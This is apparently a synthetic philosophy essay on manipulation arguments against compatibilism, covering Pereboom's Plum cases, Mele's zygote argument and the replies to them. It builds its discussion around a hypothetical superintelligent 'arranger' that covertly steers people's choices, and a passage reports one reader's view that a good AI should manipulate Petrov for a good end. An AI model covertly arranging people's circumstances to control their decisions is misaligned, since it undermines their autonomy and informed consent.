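# Manipulation Arguments against Compatibilism and a Superintelligence That Arranges People's Circumstances

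## What would it be to arrange another person's choice?

Manipulation arguments in the philosophy of free will begin with a story in which one agent covertly gets another person to make a particular choice, usually a terrible one. Most readers feel that this person does not deserve blame for it. The argument then adds that if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, ordinary people are in the same position, and it concludes that nobody in such a world deserves blame for anything. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) collects such stories, including two famous ones by Derk Pereboom, in which neuroscientists stimulate a man's brain, and Alfred Mele, in which a goddess creates an embryo knowing what the grown man will do.

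An agent could also arrange a person's choice without altering their brain or the embryo they came from, by choosing only what they encounter, such as the company they keep, the news they see, or the order in which their options come up. Parents and shopkeepers already do this imprecisely. An agent that could predict people well would do it far better, which is why people who write about artificial intelligence have also taken up the question.

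### Petrov's breakfast

On 26 September 1983 Soviet early-warning satellites reported the launch of five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who saw the report, disobeyed orders and did not pass it on to higher command. Soviet policy was to launch on warning, so passing it on could easily have started a nuclear war. In *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asks whether Petrov had free will when he made that decision. He approaches the question by changing the story a little at a time.

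The first three versions change nothing about Petrov. In the first, the incident happens as it actually did. In the second, it is still going on and he has not yet decided. In the third, it is over but nobody has learned what he did. These versions differ only in date or in what onlookers know, and Armstrong doubts that a man's freedom could depend on how much somebody else knows about him.

In the fourth version, we know that Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. (Armstrong invented the breakfast.) This too only adds to our knowledge, but it is more disturbing, because it is easier to accept that decisions have causes than that porridge caused this one. In the fifth version, some entity gives Petrov the porridge in order to determine his decision. In the sixth, a man with a gun takes him hostage and forces him to keep quiet.

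Armstrong counts serving Petrov porridge in order to influence his decision as manipulation, and holding him at gunpoint as coercion. He finds it hard to say what is wrong with the manipulation. Something had to determine what Petrov ate, and even if Petrov chose for himself, he chose from what was available that morning. Whether or not anyone planned the meal, it is the same meal and affects his decision through the same chain of causes. Planning adds only the cook's purpose. At gunpoint, Petrov still has a choice of a sort, between silence and death. Armstrong takes this to suggest that freedom depends on features outside a person and not just on internal ones.

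Garnett (2017), in *Agency and Inner Freedom*, distinguishes unfreedom that comes from outside, through chains, cages or private threats, from unfreedom that comes through aspects of oneself, such as addictions, phobias or brainwashing by a cult. The gunman's threat is plainly the first kind. The cook is harder to classify, because nobody has threatened or confined Petrov, and he has no compulsion that he would want a doctor to remove. One reader who replied to Armstrong attributed the unease to storytelling, saying that the cook has become the protagonist and Petrov a supporting character. That seems right about how the story feels, but much of the philosophical dispute is over whether it reveals anything about Petrov's freedom.

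### Four kinds of arranger

No human cook could knowingly carry out the porridge plan. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, might come closer, and the thought experiment assumes it has the necessary knowledge. Call an agent an *arranger* if it influences what people do by choosing the situations they meet, without altering their minds directly. Armstrong's story leaves open several things an arranger might be doing. These are worth separating because, on a given account of freedom, some may undermine a person's freedom while others do not.

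- A *bare foreseer* knows how its act will affect someone's choice but does not act for that reason. Suppose a machine runs the canteen. It knows that porridge leads to silence and eggs to a call up the chain of command, and it serves porridge because the eggs have gone off.
- A *one-off arranger* picks one situation in order to get one choice. The machine has plenty of eggs, wants the report to go no further, and serves porridge. If Petrov surprises it, it does nothing more.
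- A *standing arranger* keeps watching and changes the situation again if the person departs from the plan. Petrov eats his porridge and reaches for the telephone anyway, so the machine sends in a colleague who has just been reading about faulty satellites. If that fails, it tries something else.
- A *lifelong arranger* picks situations from childhood on, and so shapes the person's character. It chose the boy's teachers, his books and his first commanding officer, so that the man at the desk in 1983 would be someone who distrusts alarms. By then breakfast hardly matters.

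The bare foreseer and the one-off arranger may put the same bowl in front of Petrov, but they would have acted differently if eggs had been the food that kept him quiet. The one-off arranger would have served eggs, while the bare foreseer would have gone on serving whatever was fresh. Armstrong's verdict depends on this difference. He holds that giving Petrov a meal does not become manipulation merely because an AI learns what the meal will do, and he would have an AI know its influence on people's decisions without choosing its acts for the sake of that influence.

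The standing arranger may never have to do anything after breakfast, which raises the question of whether its readiness to act matters. Fischer (2000), in his review *The Significance of Free Will by Robert Kane*, retells a similar example from John Locke. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. The man wakes, finds there a person he has longed to see, and gladly stays. He could not have left, yet he seems to stay of his own accord. Harry Frankfurt imagined an intervener who monitors a person's brain and will step in only if the person is about to make the wrong choice. Fischer holds that a person whose monitor never steps in is still the source of what he does. Kane, who disagrees with Fischer about most other things, grants that a controller who never intervenes makes no difference to responsibility. If they are right, the standing arranger's readiness to try again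 does not make Petrov less responsible for his choice. What it actually does to him, starting with the porridge, may still be objectionable.

All four differ from an agent that directly alters a person's mind. In a case of Mele's that De Marco and Cyr quote, Sally goes to bed one of the kindest people on Earth. Overnight, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants those of a contented killer, leaving her memory intact. She wakes with a surprising desire to kill a neighbour, finds on reflection that it suits her values perfectly, and kills him. Philosophers say that such changes *bypass* the person. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* explains that Sally acquired her new attitudes in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. An arranger instead gives a person circumstances to respond to using those capacities.

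The border between the two is not sharp, and the porridge case is close to it. Armstrong never explains how the breakfast affects Petrov's decision. If it acts through blood sugar, it bypasses his judgement, and arranging his breakfast differs only in degree from giving him a mild drug. If the canteen instead seated him next to a talkative engineer who complains about the satellites, the influence would run through what he hears, believes and weighs up. The engineer is therefore a clearer example of arranging than the porridge, and where the two cases support different conclusions, the engineer case should take precedence.

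### The terms of the debate

*Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, illustrates it with a car thief called Ruppert. If determinism is true, then Ruppert's brain, his rough neighbourhood, his tendency to steal and the unlocked car he finds in an isolated lot jointly make the theft inevitable. No one could change most of these factors on the day of the theft, but an arranger could easily supply the unlocked car.

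*Compatibilism* is the view that people can act freely and be morally responsible even if determinism is true. *Incompatibilists* deny this. Some of them conclude that nobody is free. Others, called libertarians (not in the political sense), hold that people sometimes act freely, and that nothing in the past causally determines those free choices. This kind of freedom is called *libertarian freedom*.

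Kane is the most useful libertarian here because he concedes so much. In *Free Will*, he grants that many freedoms worth having would survive in a determined world. Some people would still be free from coercion, addiction or covert control while others were not, and everyone would have reason to prefer being free from them. Kane insists on only one further freedom, the power to be the ultimate source of some of one's own purposes. That power requires that a few choices in a person's past, which he calls self-forming actions, had no sufficient cause, but it does not require this of every choice. When Martin Luther broke with Rome, he declared that he could do no other. Kane allows that this may have been literally true and that Luther was responsible anyway, provided that earlier struggles, in which he could have gone either way, had made him the man he was.

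Kane's test concerns where a person's character and motives came from. It mentions circumstances only as background conditions, and these are what an arranger changes. Read literally, the test could count Petrov responsible even if porridge determined his decision that night, as long as he had helped form the character that the porridge acted on. The case of a lifelong arranger is different, because that arranger also helped form the person's character.

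*Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or praise for an act because one did it knowingly and freely. Philosophers typically define free will in terms of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, describes free will as the kind and degree of control that people need over their decisions to be blameworthy or praiseworthy for them. Most of the stories in this literature are about murderers and blame, but Petrov's case is about praise. The question is whether he still deserves credit for his finest decision if he owes it to options that someone else arranged. This question concerns responsibility for the decision itself. De Marco and Cyr set aside responsibility that comes from an earlier act, as a drunk driver's comes from drinking.

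*Autonomy* means governing one's life by values that are one's own. De Marco and Cyr cite a later argument of Fischer's that responsibility does not require autonomy, and that manipulated people make us uncomfortable because they have lost it. On that view, the Petrov raised by the lifelong arranger could deserve full credit for his decision, even though it grew out of a life someone else had planned.

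### Two compatibilist tests, and how Petrov passes them

If determinism does not rule out freedom, compatibilists owe an account of what does. Two answers dominate the discussion of manipulation.

Frankfurt answers by looking at the structure of a person's desires, which include desires about other desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and also wish that the craving didn't move him to smoke. If he lights up anyway, he acts on a desire he disowns. Roughly, Frankfurt holds that a person acts freely when he acts on a desire that he endorses and identifies with. Moore's Ruppert meets this condition because he steals and also wants to be the sort of person who steals.

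Fischer's answer, which he developed with Mark Ravizza, depends on whether the process that produced the act responds to reasons. This means that if there had been strong reasons to do something else, the same process would have responded to at least some of them. A kleptomaniac who would steal even with a policeman beside him fails this test, and Ruppert passes if a good enough reason would have stopped him.

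Suppose that after the arranged breakfast, Petrov wants to withhold the report because he doubts anyone would begin a nuclear war with five missiles. He is content to have this desire and would rather be an officer who stops to think than one who doesn't, so he meets Frankfurt's condition. Suppose also that he would have made the report if a second system had confirmed the missiles. Then his thinking responds to reasons, so he meets Fischer and Ravizza's condition as well.

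Petrov can be responding to reasons even if his decision depends on whether he ate porridge. He meets the condition if good reasons would have moved him, even if other things could have moved him too. Hunger and bad sleep affect everyone's decisions. But he would fail the condition if a meal left him too groggy to take in a second warning, so an arranger who understood the condition would avoid such meals.

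The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of compatibilism points out that someone may come to satisfy Frankfurt's or Fischer's requirements through manipulation that makes her seem unfree. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process that leads to the action be the agent's own, with such cases in mind. Kane calls the general phenomenon *covert non-constraining control*. As De Marco and Cyr paraphrase it, the victim does what he wants and intends to do, but someone else controls him so that he wants and intends only what the controller has planned. Because nothing frustrates him, he has no reason to notice the control.

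The control need not involve surgery. Fischer's review mentions a neurosurgeon who implants a whole set of mental states, and also a dictator who produces the same states in citizens by creating the right conditions, through hypnosis, drugs or powerful conditioning. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2009) connect Kane's worry with *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a community run by behavioural engineering. Its members have what Kane calls surface freedom, the ability to satisfy their desires, regardless of where those desires came from.

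Arrangers fit Kane's description to different degrees. The bare foreseer has no plan and so controls nobody. The lifelong arranger fits almost perfectly, even though it never intervenes directly in anyone's brain. The one-off arranger is harder to classify. It planned Petrov's intention that night, but it had to work with the wants he already had that morning, and it might not have been able to produce the same intention in a more obedient officer. The standing arranger has more control over the act than the one-off arranger does, but no more control over the character behind it.

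Fischer's reply to Kane works much better against the neurosurgeon than against the cook. He argues that compatibilists should distinguish between kinds of causation, not between causation by an agent and the same causation by nature. When a hidden neurologist manipulates someone's brain, the process behind the choice no longer responds properly to reasons, and it would be just as defective if no one had set it going. Ordinary deterministic causes leave the process in working order, but so does a well-chosen breakfast companion. A compatibilist who relies on responsiveness alone must therefore count the arranged Petrov as responsible, or find something other than his reasoning to object to.

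### Whether he is free, and whether anyone wrongs him

The arranged breakfast prompts two complaints that are easy to confuse. One is that Petrov did not decide freely, and the other is that the cook wronged Petrov. *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011) presents the standard form of the first complaint, in which a manipulator covertly shapes someone's mental states and the victim then does what the manipulator wants of her own volition. Many philosophers, including Kane and Pereboom, find it strongly intuitive that she is not free.

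The complaint against the cook is an ethical one and has its own literature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, medical ethicists widely accept that manipulation undermines the validity of a patient's consent, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. The disagreement is strongest over "nudges", the subtle, non-coercive influences that someone deliberately introduces into people's decisions to improve those decisions. A cafeteria that puts the fruit at eye level is arranging its customers' choices. Hardly anyone thinks the customers have lost their free will, so people who dislike the practice must be objecting to what the cafeteria does.

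Not everyone would separate the complaints. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post about building AI that guides people without manipulating them, argues that the ordinary distinction between guidance and manipulation is deeply incoherent and relies on mistaken intuitions about free will. If so, many judgements about the cook are really judgements about Petrov, which would be a reason to check each judgement separately.

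Another reader who replied to Armstrong described an adult who gives a child what looks like a water gun but fires a chemical round. The child pulls the trigger freely, but the adult is responsible for the deaths. The better the adult could predict what the child would do, the guiltier he is. Conversely, if lightning did to Petrov's brain overnight what Mele's psychologists did to Sally's, there would be as much reason to call him unfree as there is to call her unfree, but nobody would have wronged him. A third reader thought that a good AI should serve the porridge, since doing so prevented a nuclear war. Armstrong agreed that saving the world was a clearly positive case, but he still valued a degree of non-manipulation. These views are consistent, because Petrov would be steered even if there were a good reason to steer him.

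## How do Pereboom's four cases and Mele's zygote argument work?

De Marco and Cyr reduce most manipulation arguments to two premises. The first is that the manipulated person in some story is neither free nor responsible for what he does. The second, the *no-difference* premise, is that he differs in no way relevant to freedom or responsibility from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Together they imply that compatibilism is false.

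A compatibilist therefore has to reject one of the two premises. Michael McKenna, who defends compatibilism against these arguments, calls a reply *hard-line* if it accepts that the manipulated person is responsible and *soft-line* if it finds a relevant difference between that person and an ordinary determined one. Many philosophers take a hard line on some stories and a soft line on others, so the details of each story matter.

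### Professor Plum and Ms. White

Pereboom published his argument in 1995 and gave it its standard form in his 2001 book *Living Without Free Will*. It consists of four stories. In each, Professor Plum decides, for selfish reasons, to kill Ms. White, and he kills her.

In each story Plum also meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed for acting freely. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, lists four. Plum's act flows from his character and no irresistible desire drives him, as David Hume and A. J. Ayer required. He wants to be moved by his desire to kill, which meets Frankfurt's condition. His deliberation would have gone differently if his reasons had been different enough, which meets Fischer and Ravizza's. And he has the power, which Jay Wallace emphasises, to grasp moral reasons and control his behaviour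 by them, as he usually does when he has little to gain by acting selfishly. If Plum is nevertheless not responsible, all four accounts are incomplete.

In Case 1, a team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states by remote stimulation. Just before he begins to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know that he will then decide to kill White, and he does. Without the button, he would not have been selfish enough to kill her.

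In Case 2, the neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to weigh reasons in a way that is often, though not always, egoistic. They cannot control him directly. When he is later in circumstances where his selfish reasons are very strong, his programming ensures that he kills White.

In Case 3, Plum's family and community, not neuroscientists, make him as egoistic as he is in the other cases. They train him rigorously when he is too young to prevent or change the training. In the same circumstances, he makes the same decision.

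In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary human being with a normal upbringing, and determinism is true. He is as egoistic as before, and his selfish reasons, together with the background circumstances, again lead inevitably to the murder.

Pereboom expects readers to say that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could justify a change of verdict. The main change between Case 1 and Case 2 is timing. If the neuroscientists' control excuses Plum when they exert it a moment before he deliberates, it is hard to see why it would not excuse him when they exert it many years earlier. Case 3 replaces their programming with conditioning, which Matheson (2015) describes in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* as a sort of programming spread out over time. Case 4 removes the strict training, but an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world is no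 more under a child's control, and it determines the murder just as surely.

The argument does not require readers to react the same way to Plum in all four cases. On one interpretation, Pereboom expects them to think at first that Plum is responsible in Case 3. That would not damage the argument, because the verdict on Case 3 comes from comparing it with Case 2, and anyone who blames Plum in one case but not the other has to explain the difference. But the comparisons also work in reverse, and McKenna uses them to argue from Case 4 back to Case 1.

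One objection to the step to Case 4 is that other people made Plum as he is in the first three cases, but nobody did in the fourth. William Lycan suggested that our objection in such stories is precisely that the victim is another person's puppet. In reply, Pereboom imagines replacing the neuroscientists in Case 1 or Case 2 with a machine that does exactly what they did but came into existence spontaneously, without a designer. He thinks that Plum is still not responsible. A compatibilist could add a rule that manipulation by machines also removes responsibility, but Pereboom thinks the only reason to adopt it would be to rescue compatibilism.

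Matheson thinks the whole argument's success depends on the machine case, which commentators had overlooked. Anyone willing to blame Plum in that case has a reason to think that the neuroscientists' involvement was what mattered in the earlier ones. But Case 3 weakens that thought a little, because Plum's community wanted selfish children and nobody in it need have heard of White.

Pereboom then asks why Plum is not responsible. He answers that in every case, Plum's decision resulted from a deterministic process that traces back to factors beyond his control. This is an *inference to the best explanation*, which means that he accepts a hypothesis because it accounts for the evidence better than its rivals do. The evidence here is our verdict on the first three cases, and the main rival is that Plum is not responsible because someone manipulated him. If determinism is the right explanation,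 it also covers Case 4 and every other act produced this way.

Mele objects that Pereboom has not adequately supported the claim that determinism produces our verdict, partly because people react similarly to manipulation that leaves something to chance. Matheson thinks Pereboom could do without this claim. If the machine's Plum is not responsible, and no relevant difference separates him from the Plum of Case 4, then the Plum of Case 4 is not responsible either. That is enough to refute compatibilism, even if nobody can say why he isn't responsible.

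Mickelson's chapter in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will* (2017) separates what each step of Pereboom's argument would establish. Case 1 alone would show only that compatibilists have not yet found a sufficient set of conditions for freedom. If the comparisons with the later cases also succeed, no such set exists. The inference to the best explanation would then explain why.

### Why Pereboom rewrote Case 1

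The neuroscientists of the 2001 book had much more to do. They had created Plum, and when they manipulated him they used radio-like technology to produce his every state from moment to moment. Pereboom nevertheless described this Plum as someone who typically regulates his behaviour by moral reasons when his selfish reasons are weak. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, objected that the two descriptions are in tension. If the neuroscientists produce every one of Plum's states, it is unclear how he could be regulating anything. (Kristin Demetriou now publishes as Kristin Mickelson, and is the same philosopher who wrote the *Routledge Companion* chapter.)

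She argues that Pereboom faces a dilemma. If Plum keeps control of his own reasoning despite the neuroscientists, their interference is harmless, and a compatibilist can reasonably call him responsible. If they take control away from him, he is not responsible, but he also fails the compatibilist conditions that require self-regulation, so his case is no counterexample to them.

Demetriou also makes a stronger claim, that the 2001 version of Plum is not even an agent when White dies. In an ordinary person, one brain state, with the thought it realises, helps to cause the next. In Plum, the neuroscientists produce each state, and no state helps to cause the next, just as no frame of a film causes the one after it. His mental life could be exactly like an ordinary murderer's, but if Demetriou is right, he isn't doing anything, so a compatibilist can excuse him without excusing the ordinary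 murderer.

According to Matheson, this objection led Pereboom to revise the argument in his 2014 book, *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. In the new Case 1, the neuroscientists press their button once, before Plum begins to reason, and don't interfere after that. Matheson thinks the change significantly weakens the argument, presumably because the less the neuroscientists do, the easier it is to hold Plum responsible.

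Matheson would rather keep the original version. He points out that the outside world almost always helps one brain state to produce the next. A hungry man looks in his fridge, sees a cake and decides to eat it. He wouldn't have made that decision without the cake, but he is still an agent. The neuroscientists' contribution could be similar. After their first intervention, they could watch Plum's brain and supply only what his own states lack. Matheson compares them to a friend who has talked us into something, notices from our body language that we are wavering, and presses us again. On this version, each of Plum's states helps to cause the next, and the neuroscientists still control what he thinks from moment to moment.

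Demetriou had considered this kind of monitoring and rejected it, arguing that the neuroscientists remain free to decide, for their own reasons, which buttons to press. Matheson asks what "free" means here. If this freedom is compatible with determinism, Plum's states might determine which buttons the neuroscientists press. If determinism rules it out, the neuroscientists have a better kind of freedom than compatibilists offer the rest of us, and Demetriou has conceded the debate.

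Matheson seems right that constant control need not destroy agency, but his claim that his version withstands a hard-line reply is more doubtful. People blame someone who commits a crime even if a persistent friend talked them into it. The more the neuroscientists resemble such a friend, the more reason a compatibilist has to blame Plum, which is the first half of Demetriou's dilemma.

Buckareff argues that even in the rewritten Case 1, direct manipulation prevents Plum from acting intentionally at all. He relies on an example by Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist detects a man's intentions and produces in him exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body does what he intends, but how it moves is entirely up to the neurophysiologist, and many philosophers deny that the man is acting. Buckareff holds that Plum's decision likewise depends on a second person's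 intention, which it wouldn't if only natural causes determined it. The comparison looks strained, because Peacocke's neurophysiologist intervenes between the man's intention and his movement, whereas the neuroscientists press their button before Plum starts deliberating and don't intervene between his reasoning and his choice.

Even if Buckareff is right, Pereboom can start from Case 2. Mickelson's chapter reports that he offers it as a substitute if Case 1 fails, for example because its Plum is not an agent. But some compatibilists who excuse Plum in Case 1 would blame him in Case 2. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, describes Fischer as one of them. Fischer's theory requires the mechanism behind a decision to be the agent's own, and he thinks Plum's is not in Case 1. In Case 2 the neuroscientists did all their work at the beginning of Plum's life, which Fischer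 holds is compatible with responsibility.

### Diana, Ernie and Bernie

In Mele's zygote argument, the designer finishes her work even earlier. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Because she knows the laws of nature and the present state of the universe, she knows that if she creates a particular zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary, it will develop into a man called Ernie, who will do something that brings the event about. She creates the zygote for that purpose and does nothing more.

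De Marco and Cyr call this a case of *original design*. Mid-life manipulation, by contrast, alters a grown person, as the psychologists altered Sally. Ernie's counterpart, Bernie, also lives in a deterministic universe, but his zygote came about in the ordinary way, and no goddess had plans for him.

Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, quotes Mele's formal summary from 2006, which amounts to this:

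1. Ernie is neither free nor morally responsible for anything, because of how his zygote came about.
2. In a deterministic universe, ordinary zygotes have a different origin from Ernie's, but the difference is not significant for the freedom or responsibility of the people they become.
3. So determinism precludes freedom and responsibility.

Mele supports the claim that there is no significant difference by comparing two universes that contain the same zygote. Diana made it in one universe, and ordinary causes produced it in the other. It would be surprising if a difference only in what produced a single cell made one of the resulting adults free and the other unfree. Mele points out that this reasoning is consistent with both of them acting freely. However, anyone who wants to treat them differently must name a difference that matters.

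The claim that Ernie is unfree depends on how readers react to his story, and Mele says he does not share the intuition that Ernie is not responsible. Mele is not an incompatibilist, but he describes the argument as a significant part of what prevents him from "coming down off the fence" and endorsing compatibilism. He also denies that the zygote argument is strictly a manipulation argument, because Diana never manipulates anybody. Mickelson thinks the label still fits, since something very like manipulation seems to be going on and readers are reacting to it.

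Soft-line replies have far fewer grounds in Ernie's case than in Plum's. Demetriou's objection doesn't apply, because nobody ever interferes with Ernie's brain, and each of his thoughts can cause the next in the usual way. The objection that Sally's manipulators bypassed her capacities doesn't apply to Diana either, because Ernie had no capacities when she acted. Soft-line replies can appeal to little more than the fact that Diana planned what he would do.

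In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Patrick Todd uses Diana to argue for a narrower conclusion, that people in a deterministic world cannot be free to do otherwise. He asks why, if she gave Ernie free will, she isn't nervous that he will use it in a way she wouldn't like. Todd takes her confidence as a sign that Ernie is not free to do otherwise, and thinks this intuition is arguably stronger than the intuition that Ernie is not responsible. Compatibilists such as Frankfurt and Fischer, who think responsibility doesn't require that freedom, can agree that Ernie lacks it and still blame him.

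### Does Mele's conclusion follow?

Mickelson contends that the word "precludes" made Mele's 2006 argument invalid, meaning that its conclusion could be false even if its premises were true. To say that determinism precludes freedom is to say that determinism is what makes freedom impossible, but Mele's premises imply only that free people and determinism never occur together. Similarly, if nobody in a hospital ward can run, it does not follow that the ward prevents them from running, since they may all have broken legs.

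She suggests another possible explanation of Ernie's condition, *constitutive luck*, which is the fact that nobody creates the self from which he acts. Galen Strawson argues that truly free action would require a person to have made himself what he is, from nothing, and that this is impossible whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic. If constitutive luck explains why Ernie isn't free, then nobody could ever be free, and determinism is not the reason.

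Mickelson describes two ways to repair the zygote argument. Mele could weaken the conclusion to claim only that determinism and freedom can't occur together. Or he could keep the conclusion and add a premise that determinism is what makes Ernie unfree. She thinks only an inference to the best explanation could support such a premise. Mele would then have to defend the same kind of claim he criticised Pereboom for not supporting.

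Mele weakened the conclusion of the zygote argument, as Mickelson recounts in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid* (2020). She first raised her objection in 2012, in workshop comments on a paper in which he concluded that determinism precludes moral responsibility, at least for human beings who develop from normal human zygotes. In the version published in 2013, he concluded instead that no human being who develops from a normal zygote in a deterministic world is morally responsible for anything. In 2019 he restated the argument with the second premise that if Ernie is not responsible for anything, then no such human being is. Mickelson accepts that the 2013 and 2019 versions are valid, but points out that neither explains why these people lack responsibility.

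Gabriel De Marco tried to save the stronger conclusion by adding the premise that it is possible for someone to act freely. If people could act freely in some worlds but never in deterministic ones, determinism seems to be what prevents them from acting freely. Mickelson answers that the conclusion still doesn't follow, because the premises don't establish why nobody is free in deterministic worlds. She has a point about the logic, but the extra premise does exclude Strawson's explanation, on which freedom is impossible everywhere, and no other explanation is obviously as good as determinism.

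This dispute does little to help compatibilists, because Mele's weaker conclusion contradicts their view as much as the original did. But the explanation for Ernie's lack of freedom affects what he would need to be free. If determinism is the obstacle, he might be free in a world with indeterministic laws, but if the obstacle is that he didn't make himself, no change in the laws would make him free.

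### Less blame instead of none

Pereboom needs readers to agree that Plum deserves no blame at all. Todd argues that an incompatibilist doesn't have to show that much. De Marco and Cyr set out his argument in three premises: Ernie's blameworthiness is reduced; if it is reduced, then determinism by itself reduces blameworthiness; and if determinism by itself reduces blameworthiness, compatibilism is false.

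Suppose you saw Plum kill White, knew nothing about his past, and rated his blameworthiness seven out of ten. You then learn that neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life. If you lower your rating to six, you have granted Todd's third premise (he treats the programmed Plum and Ernie alike). Many people who would never lower it to zero might lower it to six.

The premise that looks vulnerable is that compatibilism is false if determinism reduces blame. Compatibilists hold that people in a deterministic world can be blameworthy, and someone who deserves only some blame is still blameworthy. Todd replies that if determinism reduces responsibility at all, it removes it entirely. Plum might seem to deserve less blame because factors beyond his control partly explain his character. If determinism is true, such factors explain his character entirely, and Todd thinks that if partial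 dependence reduces blame, total dependence must remove it. He sees no feature of determinism that would reduce blame without removing it.

Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that compatibilists can accept that determinism reduces responsibility without giving up their view. Tierney (2012), in *A maneuver around the modified manipulation argument*, adds that Todd helps compatibilists, because treating responsibility as a matter of degree gives them a better reply to the original manipulation argument. A compatibilist who feels uneasy about blaming Plum no longer has to explain the feeling away, because she can say that he deserves some blame, but less than the crime would usually warrant. Khoury, in *Manipulation and mitigation*, responds to this exchange with a parallel argument for compatibilism, which he considers just as powerful as Todd's.

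Compatibilists must then explain why determinism reduces blame. In *Manipulation and Degrees of Blameworthiness*, Montminy and Tinney (2018) explain why the Plum of Case 1 deserves less blame than an ordinary murderer. Doing the right thing is harder for him, since he would refrain from killing in only a small proportion of similar situations where he could profit from it. Their reply is partly hard-line, because they think Plum is blameworthy, and partly soft-line, because they find a difference between him and people who have not been manipulated.

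Difficulty can't justify blaming Ernie less than Bernie, because if Bernie grew from an identical zygote and had the same upbringing, he would find it just as hard to do the right thing. So a reader who blames Ernie less on learning about Diana must either blame Bernie less too, as Todd says, or hold that Diana's plan matters even though it makes Ernie no different from Bernie.

### Where the arrangers fit

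A lifelong arranger is most like the community in Case 3. Both shape a character through what a child encounters, and both begin before the child is old enough to object. But the arranger has a particular decision in mind, as Diana did, whereas Plum's community only wanted him to be selfish. If Pereboom's comparisons hold, this difference doesn't matter, because he argues that Plum isn't responsible in any of the cases, from the one where neuroscientists foresee the murder to the one where nobody planned his upbringing. The Petrov whom an arranger raised to distrust alarms would then deserve no credit for keeping quiet, but in a deterministic world, neither would an officer who came to distrust alarms without anyone arranging it.

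The standing arranger resembles the neuroscientists of the 2001 version as Matheson describes them. They watch Plum and push again when he wavers, and the arranger watches Petrov and sends in a colleague when he reaches for the telephone. But the neuroscientists push on Plum's brain, while the arranger has to give Petrov something new to think about and wait to see how he responds. Matheson's badgering friend is an even closer match, and most people would not accept such a friend as an excuse for murder.

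Plum's neuroscientists differ from the bare foreseer because they press their button for the sake of what it will do. Someone who merely knew what Plum would do in Case 4 would be a closer match, as would a goddess who created Ernie's zygote because Mary wanted a child and who happened to know what Ernie would do at thirty.

None of the stories contains a one-off arranger. The new Case 1 comes closest in its timing, since the neuroscientists intervene once, shortly before the decision. But their button changes how Plum reasons, while seating the engineer beside Petrov in the canteen changes only what Petrov has to reason about. Pereboom keeps Plum's circumstances much the same throughout and varies where his selfishness comes from. A one-off arranger works with the character a person already has and chooses their circumstances.

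A fifth case would fill the gap. In it, Plum has had a normal upbringing and is as selfish as in the other four. Someone who wants White dead and understands Plum well lets him find out that he really will inherit her house, then leaves the two of them alone together. Most people would probably blame both Plum and the schemer for the murder. Pereboom could still deny that Plum is responsible, if determinism is true, but he would have to argue from Case 4. The schemer's role by itself gives little reason to excuse Plum, so an argument against compatibilism could not easily begin with this case.

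## Could the manipulated person be responsible after all?

Few people would excuse Plum because a schemer had let him know about an inheritance. Hard-liners hold that he may be responsible even when neuroscientists press the button. They know this sounds odd, and they mostly argue that we should trust our reaction to the button less than we usually do.

McKenna thinks compatibilists will have to take this line sooner or later. A compatibilist who takes a soft line names something Plum lacks, and an incompatibilist can rewrite the story so that Plum has it, as Pereboom did with Case 1. Compatibilists could avoid this only if nobody could reproduce, by design, the kind of deterministic process that leads to an ordinary free act. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, sees no good reason to believe this is impossible. He advises compatibilists to repair a defective story themselves,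 so that the manipulated person meets all their conditions, and then to defend the claim that he might be responsible.

### From Case 4 back to Case 1

McKenna takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. He first describes the Plum of Case 4 more fully. This Plum can feel remorse, ambivalence or pride about killing White. He resents injuries, feels gratitude, and went through the same moral development as any psychologically healthy person.

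Whether Plum is responsible in Case 4 is the point in dispute, so neither compatibilists nor incompatibilists may assume an answer. McKenna thinks that someone with no settled view about determinism should say it is *not clear* that Plum is not responsible. Because Pereboom insists that no relevant difference separates one case from the next, McKenna extends this verdict to Case 3, then Case 2, then Case 1.

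McKenna does not conclude that Plum in Case 1 is responsible. He expects some readers to call this a cop-out, but he replies that the incompatibilist is the one making an argument, and that credible doubt about its first premise is enough to resist it.

Pereboom replied in 2008 by distinguishing two ways of being undecided. A *confirmed agnostic* believes that no further inquiry could settle whether determined people are responsible, and she would indeed have to stay undecided about Case 1. A *neutral inquirer* has no belief yet but is open to considerations that would give her one, which can include a similar case with a clearer verdict. In the same way, a judge who is unsure how to decide a dispute does not become unsure about a precedent just because it matches the dispute in every relevant respect.

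McKenna agrees that neutral inquirers are the right audience and that Case 1 should push them some way towards incompatibilism. But he thinks other examples push the other way, such as that of a woman called Ann. When she was a child, one of her parents died slowly while undergoing an early and barbaric form of chemotherapy. Ann came away convinced that nobody should squander life, and this shaped everything she did afterwards. She had no say in acquiring the conviction, yet she regards her history as a source of her freedom, and most people would hold her responsible for acting on that conviction. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly discusses similar examples, in which a religious conversion, the birth of a child or a change in hormones transforms somebody's outlook.

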